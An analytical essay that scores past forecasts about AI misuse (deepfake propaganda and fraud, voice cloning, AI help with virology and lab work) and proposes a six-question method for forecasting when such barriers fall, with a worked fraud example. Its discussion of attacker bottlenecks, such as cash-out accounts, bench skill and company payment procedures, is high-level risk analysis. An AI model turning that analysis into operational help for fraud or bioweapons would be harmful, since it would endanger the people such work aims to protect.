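### Expensive fakes and cheap edits

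In 2019, many people argued that propagandists did not need deepfakes. Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019) quotes a researcher of Russian campaigns who expected deepfakes to be "less of a problem than funny memes". A propagandist can slow down a real video to make a politician seem drunk, or give an old photograph a false caption. Both methods are quick and cheap, and need no technical expertise.

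The argument has held up well for propaganda, where old footage with a new caption still works. It does not extend to fraud, because a scammer posing as someone's daughter cannot use an existing recording to answer her parent's questions. Axios was also too optimistic about detection when it reported that deepfakes could fool people but not computers.

Helmus, writing for RAND in 2022, also thought the resources required would limit misuse. A good deepfake took money, skill, an actor and many thousands of images, and the months of preparation would give intelligence agencies a chance to discover the plan. But he called these limits "relatively time-bound" and predicted that people would one day make highly realistic deepfakes with a smartphone app. He was right that the limits would weaken, although he too gave no date.

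Nextgov's *The Deepfake Arms Race is Heating Up* (2022) reports an objection from Matthew Stamm, an engineer who works on detecting fake media. He agreed that outstanding deepfakes were neither easy nor cheap to make, but was not sure how much that affected how well they worked. The Cruise videos had to convince millions of viewers, while a fraudster has to fool only one person over the phone, so the price of an outstanding deepfake was a poor guide to what a fraud would cost.

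### The alarmed forecasts

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues looked at what might become possible within five years. They saw no obvious reason why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from real recordings. The voice-cloning model VALL-E appeared as the five years ended, and by 2025 listeners usually thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person. They also suggested that a chatbot might eventually pose as someone else in a video chat. The synthetic colleagues in the Arup fraud came close to that in early 2024.

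Brundage and colleagues also wrote that AI was likely to master tasks early if they had plentiful examples, quick feedback or an accurate simulation. Much the same features later made software skills easy for models to learn. The researchers warned against expecting rapid progress everywhere, and named robotics as a field that had changed much less. One of their scenarios, in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister, has not happened.

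The scenarios are hard to score because the paper presented them as illustrations and said that some might never happen. Even a more precise prediction can be impossible to check. The paper cites a survey in which 62% of respondents at a security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a person or a program wrote a fraudulent email, so nobody knows whether the 62% were right.

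In *Deep Fakes* (2018), the law professors Chesney and Citron correctly predicted that deepfake technology would spread rapidly to unsophisticated users and become harder to detect. They also warned of harm to privacy, democracy and national security.

They later replied, in Stanford CIS's *All's Clear for Deepfakes*, to two sceptics, Hwang and the Russia specialist Keir Giles, who had called deepfakes the "dog that never barked". *All's Clear for Deepfakes* cites a count of about 15,000 deepfake videos online, of which 96% were sexual. Nearly all of those put women's faces into pornography without their consent. Hwang had argued that the big platforms would push deepfakes onto sites with too few users for the videos to have a major effect. That might defeat a propaganda campaign, but a sexual deepfake can do great damage even if it reaches only the victim's family and colleagues.

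### Warnings about elections

In 2019, some experts expected deepfakes to threaten the 2020 American presidential election. GigaLaw's *Deepfake Videos Pose Threat to 2020 Election, Security Researchers Warn* warns of a "grave threat" unless the press adopts strict rules for checking videos. CNET's *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think* reports that other experts considered a disruptive deepfake of a candidate unlikely, and they were right about 2020.

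The warnings returned before the 2024 elections, when the World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk for the next two years. The United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and the European Union all voted that year. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decisively changed a result. The strongest possible exception was a fake audio recording released just before Slovakia's September 2023 election.

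Showing that a fake "decisively changed a result" is hard, because nobody can observe how people would have voted without it. Small effects could have gone unnoticed.

The warnings may also have helped prevent the harm. Raza thinks there is little evidence that research on detection did so, because journalists and ordinary users, not detection software, identified most of the fakes. That is a good reason to doubt that the software helped, but years of publicity may have taught journalists and users to be suspicious. If so, an alarmed forecast could look wrong because people acted on it.

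The cautious and the alarmed forecasters tended to make opposite mistakes.

| Forecast | Claim about a barrier | Outcome | Claim about harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Cloned voices could become indistinguishable from real ones | Largely right | Impersonation fraud; fake videos of leaders | Fraud grew; fake videos of leaders had little proven effect |
| Chesney and Citron, 2018 | Rapid spread; harder detection | Right | Damage to privacy, democracy and national security | Right about privacy; less clear for the rest |
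| Axios, 2019 | Computers can detect deepfakes | Mostly wrong | Little advantage for propagandists | Mostly right so far |
| Hwang, 2020 | Time and data limit tailored fakes; detection holds back crude ones | Right only briefly about time and data; wrong about detection | Narrower risk of disinformation than many feared | Mostly right so far |

### Where the harm appeared

Raza's May 2026 paper compares the threats researchers studied with the harm people reported. It classifies 438 papers on deepfake detection published from 2017 to 2025. Of the 389 that addressed a named threat, 276 (71%) concerned video of public figures and 111 concerned audio. Only one was mainly about intimate images made by the victim's peers, and none was about live fakes. Most of the audio papers tested detection on prepared recordings, so they offered little help to someone during a suspicious call.

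Meanwhile, harm to private individuals grew, and not only in the fraud complaints. In South Korea in 2024, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools and thousands of people, and over 80% of the suspects identified were minors. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child sexual abuse images, assessed 13 AI-generated videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025.

The last increase is about 260-fold, but that ratio is easy to misread because it starts from only 13 videos. The number of videos assessed depends on where analysts look and what people report, and one offender can make hundreds. An AI-generated abuse video also may not depict a real, identifiable child, so the count is a poor measure of the images that classmates make of each other.

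Counts of complaints, victims and videos have no common unit, so they cannot show which harm is largest. Much intimate material circulates in private groups that no one monitors, and the records come mainly from English-speaking and Western countries. The comparison also gives more weight to harms that victims know about, because a defrauded family can file a complaint, while voters influenced by a fake may never know it.

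The 71% figure is also uncertain. Raza's sample includes few papers from security conferences, where research on fraud and intimate images is more likely to appear. Keyword rules sorted the papers, with no separate check by hand. When a paper fitted two categories equally well, though, the rules kept it out of the public-figure group. The evidence is strong enough to show that research neglected private victims, but not by how much.

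### A virology test passed years early

Forecasts about biological risk are easier to examine because they contain numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated how this chance would change if AI acquired certain capabilities, and when it would acquire them.

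Most survey participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
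| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% |

Anyone who accepted these figures should have raised their estimate of the risk fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, when o3 passed the test. The two estimates together also imply that an early pass had seemed unlikely. The higher one was conditional on AI matching the team in early 2026. Someone who held both could have given this at most a 20% chance, since 20% of 1.5% already makes up the whole 0.3%. This is only a rough check, because the medians come from different people.

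The estimate for the written test is also strange because it is slightly higher than the estimate for AI that lets half of non-experts make a virus, a far more dangerous ability. The difference may be noise. Participants may also have assumed that any AI able to match the virologists would be very capable in other ways, which would have been natural if they expected such an AI in the 2030s. o3 passed the test early, without those other abilities.

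Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets a more demanding condition: a trial would have to find that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and experts would have to judge AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%. The number of people able to engineer a virus would grow elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, mainly because Righetti assumes that the newly capable people are less likely to try. The 90% range for the higher estimate is 0.15% to 13%, so a forecaster who accepts the whole model could still be unsure whether the risk had changed much.

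### A laboratory trial that surprised forecasters the other way

The institute also asked people to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these predictions with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
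|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had expected AI to pass the written test later than it did, and then they expected it to help novices more than it did. These errors are compatible, because people who treat the test as a good measure of practical help will expect a model that passes it to be very useful in a laboratory.

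The virologists did worst, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk moved less than the earlier survey implied. This second group began forecasting months after o3 had passed the virology test, yet its median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, under a slightly broader definition of an epidemic. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. People's statements about how a result would change their beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how they, or people like them, respond to it.

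The outcome in 2028 will not settle which estimate is right. A year without such an epidemic has a probability of 99.7% if the risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so it would be very weak evidence for the lower estimate.

### Errors that recur

Forecasters often treat today's cost as a constant. RAND's December 2023 commentary *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* states that viral deepfakes require "huge amounts of resources". Its example was the Tom Cruise videos, which were almost three years old by then. If costs had fallen fourfold a year, as they did for some other AI tasks, an equally good video would have cost about a fiftieth as much when the commentary appeared. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for face swaps, but it was clearly wrong to assume it was zero. Helmus had included a warning about time when he used the same example, but the commentary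 omitted it.

The commentary was more reliable about harm. It observed that propaganda about the war between Israel and Hamas relied mostly on memes, false stories and real videos taken out of context, even though anyone with an email address could already use an image generator.

People who worry about AI more often mistake ease of production for harm. CNTI's *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, from a research centre on news and technology, reports that the number of deepfakes online grew tenfold from 2022 to 2023 and presents the record number of elections in 2024 as a cause for alarm. But if 96% of deepfakes are sexual, as in the earlier count, the total mostly measures sexual abuse. Even political deepfakes affect an election only if people believe them and vote differently as a result.

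Prominent victims also distract forecasters from the people a technology newly exposes. Helmus observed that lesser-known people, such as intelligence agents, would be hard to imitate because doing so required thousands of images. Yet the same paper describes a Philadelphia man who reported wiring $9,000 to a stranger in 2020 because he thought he heard his son calling from jail, and a chief executive who sent €220,000 after a call from someone who sounded like his boss. These cases attracted far less attention than the Cruise videos but were better evidence of what was coming, because cheaper cloning newly exposed people like the son rather than film stars.

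These cases are too few to show how often such forecasts fail. If four of six independent forecasts had been wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 96%. The forecasts here are not independent, because Helmus relied heavily on Hwang, and the 2023 commentary reused Helmus's main example. Famous forecasts are also an unrepresentative sample, since people remember the ones that were strikingly right or wrong.

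Many past forecasts about these barriers cannot be marked right or wrong because they use words such as "eventually" and "over time", which fit almost any date. Giving a probability helps only when there are many such forecasts to check, since a single forecast of 50% is compatible with either outcome. Righetti mentions one example, a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years.

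Larger sets of precise questions will provide better evidence, but slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a tournament with questions that resolve as late as 2030. The institute can't test until then whether people who forecast well over two or three years also do so over five to eight.

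## A procedure for forecasting whether a barrier will fall

Forecasters who decide in advance what to ask about a barrier are less likely to assume that it will stay as hard to overcome as it is today, or that whatever is easy to produce will cause harm. This procedure combines the mechanisms behind voice cloning, software skill, laboratory work and payments. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

The forecaster first writes out the attack chain, names the actor and finds the bottleneck. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start by choosing an actor, a target and a type of attack. Their categories for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they drop the implausible ones and keep a small representative set. They split each step into smaller ones until an expert can estimate the chance of success for each, and leave out any step the attacker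 could skip. Smaller steps are easier to judge, but experts may each picture a different way of doing them, and the combined estimates may then describe an attack that could never happen.

The team also checked whether a reviewer was actually reading the numbers. It falsified three of the twelve estimates it sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. A single reviewer is weak evidence, but the check takes little effort and is easy to copy.

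### Six questions about a barrier

| Question | Answer that favours erosion | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Do different targets share what the step demands? | Yes | Pooled data can then teach it |
| Can anyone check success quickly and cheaply? | Yes | A model can practise and retry |
| Does the step take place in digital form? | Yes | A model can do it without hands or materials |
| Does lawful demand pay for the improvement? | Yes | Attackers get the research free |
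| Does it depend on a person or institution that can refuse or adapt? | No | Nobody pushes the cost back up |
| Is there a way round it? | Yes | The barrier can stop mattering while it still stands |

Attackers seldom fund the research that helps them, so the list includes lawful demand for the same capability. When Baidu announced its few-sample voice cloning in 2018, its lead researcher suggested that a mother could have an audiobook reader tell bedtime stories in her voice. *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* (Gent, 2018) also mentions video games, translation and people who have lost the ability to talk. Customers like these pay for better clones, which fraudsters can then use without funding the work, whereas money laundering has no lawful customers to pay for improvements.

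One answer can outweigh all the others, so counting them would be a mistake. A barrier may persist because a bank can hold a payment, even if everything else favours erosion. An easy way around a strong barrier can also make it irrelevant.

### Standing in February 2018

Suppose a forecaster at the end of February 2018 wanted to know whether the need for long recordings would keep protecting ordinary people from voice cloning. The forecaster could have answered most of the questions from published evidence.

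Different voices have a lot in common. *VoiceLoop* (Taigman, Wolf and colleagues, July 2017) described a Facebook system that added a new voice by adjusting only the speaker embedding. It could learn from YouTube recordings of public speeches, even with clapping and background noise. *Fitting New Speakers Based on a Short Untranscribed Sample* (February 2018) added a network that computed the embedding directly from a recording, without a transcript. Baidu published much the same idea that month, and its experiments showed that a wider pool of speakers could improve a clone more than extra recordings of the target could.

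Arık and colleagues could also check their results cheaply. They had built software to test whether a cloned voice matched its speaker, and they could pay people online to rate the clones. The work was entirely digital, and voice cloning had many lawful customers.

Nobody was well placed to refuse an attacker the software or the voice recordings, because Facebook's team had released its code and models and few people could keep their voices off the internet. Some defenders could adapt, though. A voice forensics expert told Gent that advanced software could easily detect synthetic speech. The security researcher Nitesh Saxena replied, in effect, that people would become more vulnerable over time because human hearing can't improve the way biometric systems can. An attacker could also get round the barrier, for example by hiring a mimic or phoning the target to record her.

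The answers therefore pointed strongly towards erosion. They gave no date, so the forecaster would have turned to the trend in required audio.

| Announced | System | Speech needed from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | Adobe's VoCo | 20 minutes |
| April 2017 | Lyrebird | 1 minute |
| February 2018 | Baidu | 10 snippets, at most 50 seconds in all |

The Lyrebird figure was a start-up's claim about a service it had not yet launched, according to The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone’s voice from just 1 minute* (2017). If the requirement kept falling at the average rate between VoCo and Baidu, three seconds would be enough by about April 2019. Leaving out VoCo and using the rate between Lyrebird and Baidu would move that date to 2031, twelve years later.

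The required sample length fell sooner than the faster trend predicted. The trend implied that five seconds of speech would be enough in early 2019, but a Google system could clone a voice from five seconds in June 2018. According to *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (2018), listeners gave its clones of new speakers at least 4.1 out of 5 for naturalness. But the clones scored only 3.0 to 3.3 for similarity to the real person, compared with 4.3 to 4.7 for two real recordings of one speaker. The paper concluded that the clones were not good enough to be confused with the real person.

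Its experiments also supported the answer about pooled data. When the researchers trained the network that summarises voices on 18,000 speakers instead of about 1,200, similarity rose from 2.2 to 3.0. The extra recordings were easy to collect because they needed no transcripts and could be of lower quality.

In January 2023, VALL-E made it possible to clone a voice convincingly from three seconds of speech. In *VALL-E 2*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported scores at least as good as those of real recordings on two standard speech datasets. Much of the work on this version went into stabilizing the output, because the original could get stuck in a loop.

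A forecaster using the faster trend would have expected systems to accept the sample slightly later than they did, and the threat to arrive almost four years before it did. The trend measured how much audio a system accepted, regardless of the quality of the result. To make a useful forecast, a forecaster has to fix the quality first, for example "good enough that most listeners think it is the same person", and then estimate how much audio that takes.

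### Laboratory skill and payment procedures

Voice samples were an easy case because nearly all the answers agreed. Hands-on laboratory skill and a company's unpublished payment procedure are harder.

| Question | Laboratory skill | Payment procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared across targets? | Partly, but much of it goes unrecorded | The outline is, the random details are not |
| Quick, cheap check? | No, results can take days | Only by trying it, which may alert the company |
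| Digital? | Planning is, bench work is not | Yes |
| Lawful demand? | Yes, from medicine and industry | For payment software, but not for one company's secrets |
| Can someone refuse or adapt? | Suppliers and hired laboratories can | Staff and banks can |
| A way round? | Hired laboratories and robots | Theft, or an employee who knows the procedure |

The answers for laboratory skill suggest splitting the barrier into planning, which should erode, and bench work, which should last longer. This fits a study described by CSIS, in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol compared with people who had only the internet. The trial with 153 novices found no significant effect on finishing the core laboratory tasks.

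Even experts still have to make and test their designs, which is slow. CSIS describes researchers who used AI in 2026 to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had to make and test nearly 300 to get 16 that worked. A better model might raise that success rate, but the tests would still take time.

Lawful demand for lab automation is the best reason to doubt that bench skill will remain a barrier. Drug companies would pay a great deal for robots that could do bench work, and the same robots would make up for a novice's lack of skill. Permission from whoever owned or sold the robots would then replace skill as the barrier.

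The Arup fraudsters deceived an employee who could make the payments, so they didn't have to guess the payment procedure, which looks hard to do. The forecast should therefore be about access to people and computers, because the barrier could fall quickly that way even if no model ever learns to predict a supplier number.

### How accurate such forecasts have been

Studies of past technology forecasts give a starting probability, although they disagree widely. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checks whether events happened close to the predicted date. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a panel's judgments of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti,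 2018) uses scores that ten US Army scientists gave to 81 predictions from the 1990s about the year 2020.

| Study | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fye, up to 10 years ahead | Happened within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% |
| Fye, 11 years or more ahead | The same | 14% |
| Albright | Good and timely, in the panel's judgment | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | The technology existed by the date | 76% on average |

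Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different tests. Under Fye's rule, a ten-year forecast is right only if the event comes between the seventh and thirteenth years. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as right if the technology had arrived at any time before the deadline, in any country, even if armies were only trying it out. They also removed the forecasters' caveats and did not count technologies that nobody had predicted. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) still puts accuracy at 76% or better, depending on the definition.

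Forecasts about information were more accurate than forecasts about physical effects. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy scores were 0.87 for sensing, computing and communication and 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in other fields. These results give some support for asking whether a step is digital, although Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the gap are far from obvious.

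Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The six questions organise expert judgment, so they should be a better guide to whether a barrier will fall than to when.

For dates, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast the errors of a simple trend grow. They tested the result on the costs of 53 technologies by pretending to stand at past dates. If a forecaster fits the trend to m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error, measured in units of one year's random variation, is

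(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ inside the brackets comes from accumulated random shocks, and the τ²/m comes from uncertainty about the true trend. The formula requires more than three changes, but the three voice-cloning figures from 2018 supply only two, so we cannot use it to estimate their error.

With five yearly changes and a forecast five years ahead, the formula gives 20, so the typical error is √20, or about 4.5 times one year's variation. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster vary more, with one year's variation equal to roughly three quarters (0.76) of the yearly rate of improvement, both on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying 4.5 by 0.76 gives an error of about 3.4 years in the date. A forecast of "in five years" should therefore be read as about two to eight years.

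Adding a second trend method helps less than it seems to. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from trends based on time with forecasts from trends based on total production, and both usually erred in the same direction by a similar amount.

### A worked forecast

Every probability in this example is illustrative. At the end of 2026, a forecaster asks two questions about a live video call in which software plays the daughter without a human performer. Will a lone fraudster with a good laptop be able to run such a call by the end of 2030, with a face and voice good enough to convince half of parents? Will completed frauds of this kind then rise by at least half?

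The forecaster starts with a 60% chance, or odds of 1.5 to 1, that some leading system will do it in time. This figure is between Albright's result and Kott and Perconti's. Faces and voices have much in common across people, the step is digital, and companies want lifelike avatars for lawful uses, so the forecaster triples the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. The forecaster adjusts only once because the three answers overlap, and nobody has measured how large that adjustment should be.

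The next step is to estimate the dates and the diffusion lag before the capability reaches a laptop. For example, there might be a 50% chance that the lag is one year, a 30% chance that it is two years and a 20% chance that it is three.

| A leading system first does it in | Chance | Chance that laptops follow by the end of 2030 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 2028 | 25% | 80% | 20% |
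| 2029 | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 2030 | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Later or never | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 57.5% |

Another step may then bind. The software also has to talk like the daughter when her parent asks unexpected questions, which the forecaster gives a 60% chance. The fraudsters need enough bank accounts to take in more money, which gets 50%. If these are independent, the chance of a large rise in completed frauds is

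0.575 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.17.

So the forecaster could correctly give the barrier an 82%, 58% or 17% chance of falling, depending on whether "falling" means that a leading system can overcome it, that a laptop can, or that harm increases. The last figure is the least certain. If the chance of having enough accounts is anywhere from 25% to 75%, the chance of more harm ranges from 9% to 26%.

### When one model improves several steps

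The steps are unlikely to be independent, since a better model would probably improve both the picture and the conversation. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the laptop video and the conversation each have a 90% chance. If it is slow, they have 25% and 30%. The averages are still 57.5% and 60%, but the chance of getting both is 44%, up from 35% if the steps were independent.

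Whether cash-out remains a barrier to fraud depends on whether fraudsters or banks make better use of AI. Fraudsters could use it to recruit money mules, and banks could use it to find those mules.

| Assumption | Chance of enough accounts (fast, slow) | Chance of a large rise in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| All steps independent | 50% throughout | 17% |
| Video and conversation improve together | 50%, 50% | 22% |
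| AI also helps fraudsters get accounts | 65%, 35% | 28% |
| AI helps banks more | 35%, 65% | 17% |

No step has become easier on average in any row, but the answer ranges from 17% to 28%. The effect grows with the number of steps that depend on the same model. If three steps each have a 50% chance of becoming easy and are independent, the chance that all three become easy is 12.5%. If each instead has an 80% chance when progress is fast and a 20% chance when it is slow, and fast and slow progress are equally likely, the chance that all three become easy is 26%.

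When one model drives several steps, multiplying separate estimates will therefore usually make a harmful outcome look too unlikely. The SaferAI team's companion paper on cyberattacks represents each attack as a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which one quantity can depend on another. The team then draws many random values from the experts' ranges to get a spread of results. A forecaster without software for this can calculate one answer for fast progress and another for slow, as in the table.

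### Signs that a barrier is weakening

An indicator is most useful when the forecaster decides beforehand which number it would change.

- Falling black-market prices suggest that a service has become easier to supply. A rising price for bank accounts would suggest that the bottleneck has moved to cash-out. Advertised prices can mislead, because many sellers are frauds themselves.
- Smaller samples in published methods matter if the quality of the result stays the same or improves. The 2018 trend went wrong by ignoring quality.
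- Trials with novices measure the actor who matters most for many barriers. Murray and colleagues regard such studies as among the most comprehensive evidence, but they are expensive, apply to particular models and quickly go out of date. Repeating a modest trial with each generation of models would probably be more useful than running one very large trial.
- An open-weight release that matches a closed model on the relevant step shortens the estimate of the diffusion lag. A high average score on general tests is weaker evidence.
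- Test results help only while a test still separates good models from better ones. Murray and colleagues exclude tests that leading models have nearly mastered.
- Changes in criminals' hiring can show what they still cannot automate. Scam compounds were still advertising in 2026 for people to appear on video calls.

Suppose those advertisements disappear in 2029, and the forecaster thinks this is four times as likely if laptop video calls will work by the end of 2030 as if they won't. The odds of 1.35 to 1 become 5.4 to 1, and the probability rises from 58% to 84%. If the police had just closed the compounds, the advertisements would have disappeared anyway, so the estimate should hardly change.

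Incident reports will eventually be the best evidence of harm, but Murray and colleagues think there are still too few involving AI to produce reliable statistics.

### Objections to the procedure

The six questions were written after the events they explain. Anyone who knows that voice cloning became easy and laboratory work stayed hard can find questions that separate the two, so the 2018 back-test shows only that the questions fit a case that helped inspire them. Farmer and Lafond's tests were stricter because they applied one fixed formula to thousands of forecasts. A fair test of the six questions would fix their wording now, have several people answer them for barriers that may or may not fall, and score the forecasts years later.

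There are also too few cases to show how much each answer should count. Six yes-or-no questions allow 64 combinations of answers, and the handful of well-documented barriers covers very few of them. Many different weightings would fit this history but give different forecasts for the next barrier. Until there are more cases, tripling the odds in the worked forecast is a guess, and a forecaster should also show the result without it. Leaving the odds at 1.5 to 1, and scaling the dates down to match, reduces the 17% to about 13%.

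Abrupt gains are a more serious problem because they can make even a careful forecast wrong. An attack with a single bottleneck should improve in sudden jumps between periods of little progress, as in the simulations by McNerney and colleagues, and chance should play a large part. Within a year, models tested on AISI's simulated networks went from failing most attempts at a complete intrusion to succeeding in every completed run on a harder network.

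Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break suddenly, but argue that these breaks are not large and common enough to make forecasting useless. Their evidence is only partly reassuring, because they dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies for not clearly improving, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Their method can therefore estimate how far a falling cost may stray from its trend, but not when a barrier that has stayed constant will start to fall.

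For a barrier like that, the forecaster can add an explicit chance of a jump. If there is a 10% chance each year that a new method removes the barrier, the chance over four years is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, even if every published trend is flat. The 10% is a judgment that should take into account the answers to the six questions. It should be higher for a digital step with easily checked results and many paying customers than for a step that requires getting past a suspicious bank clerk.
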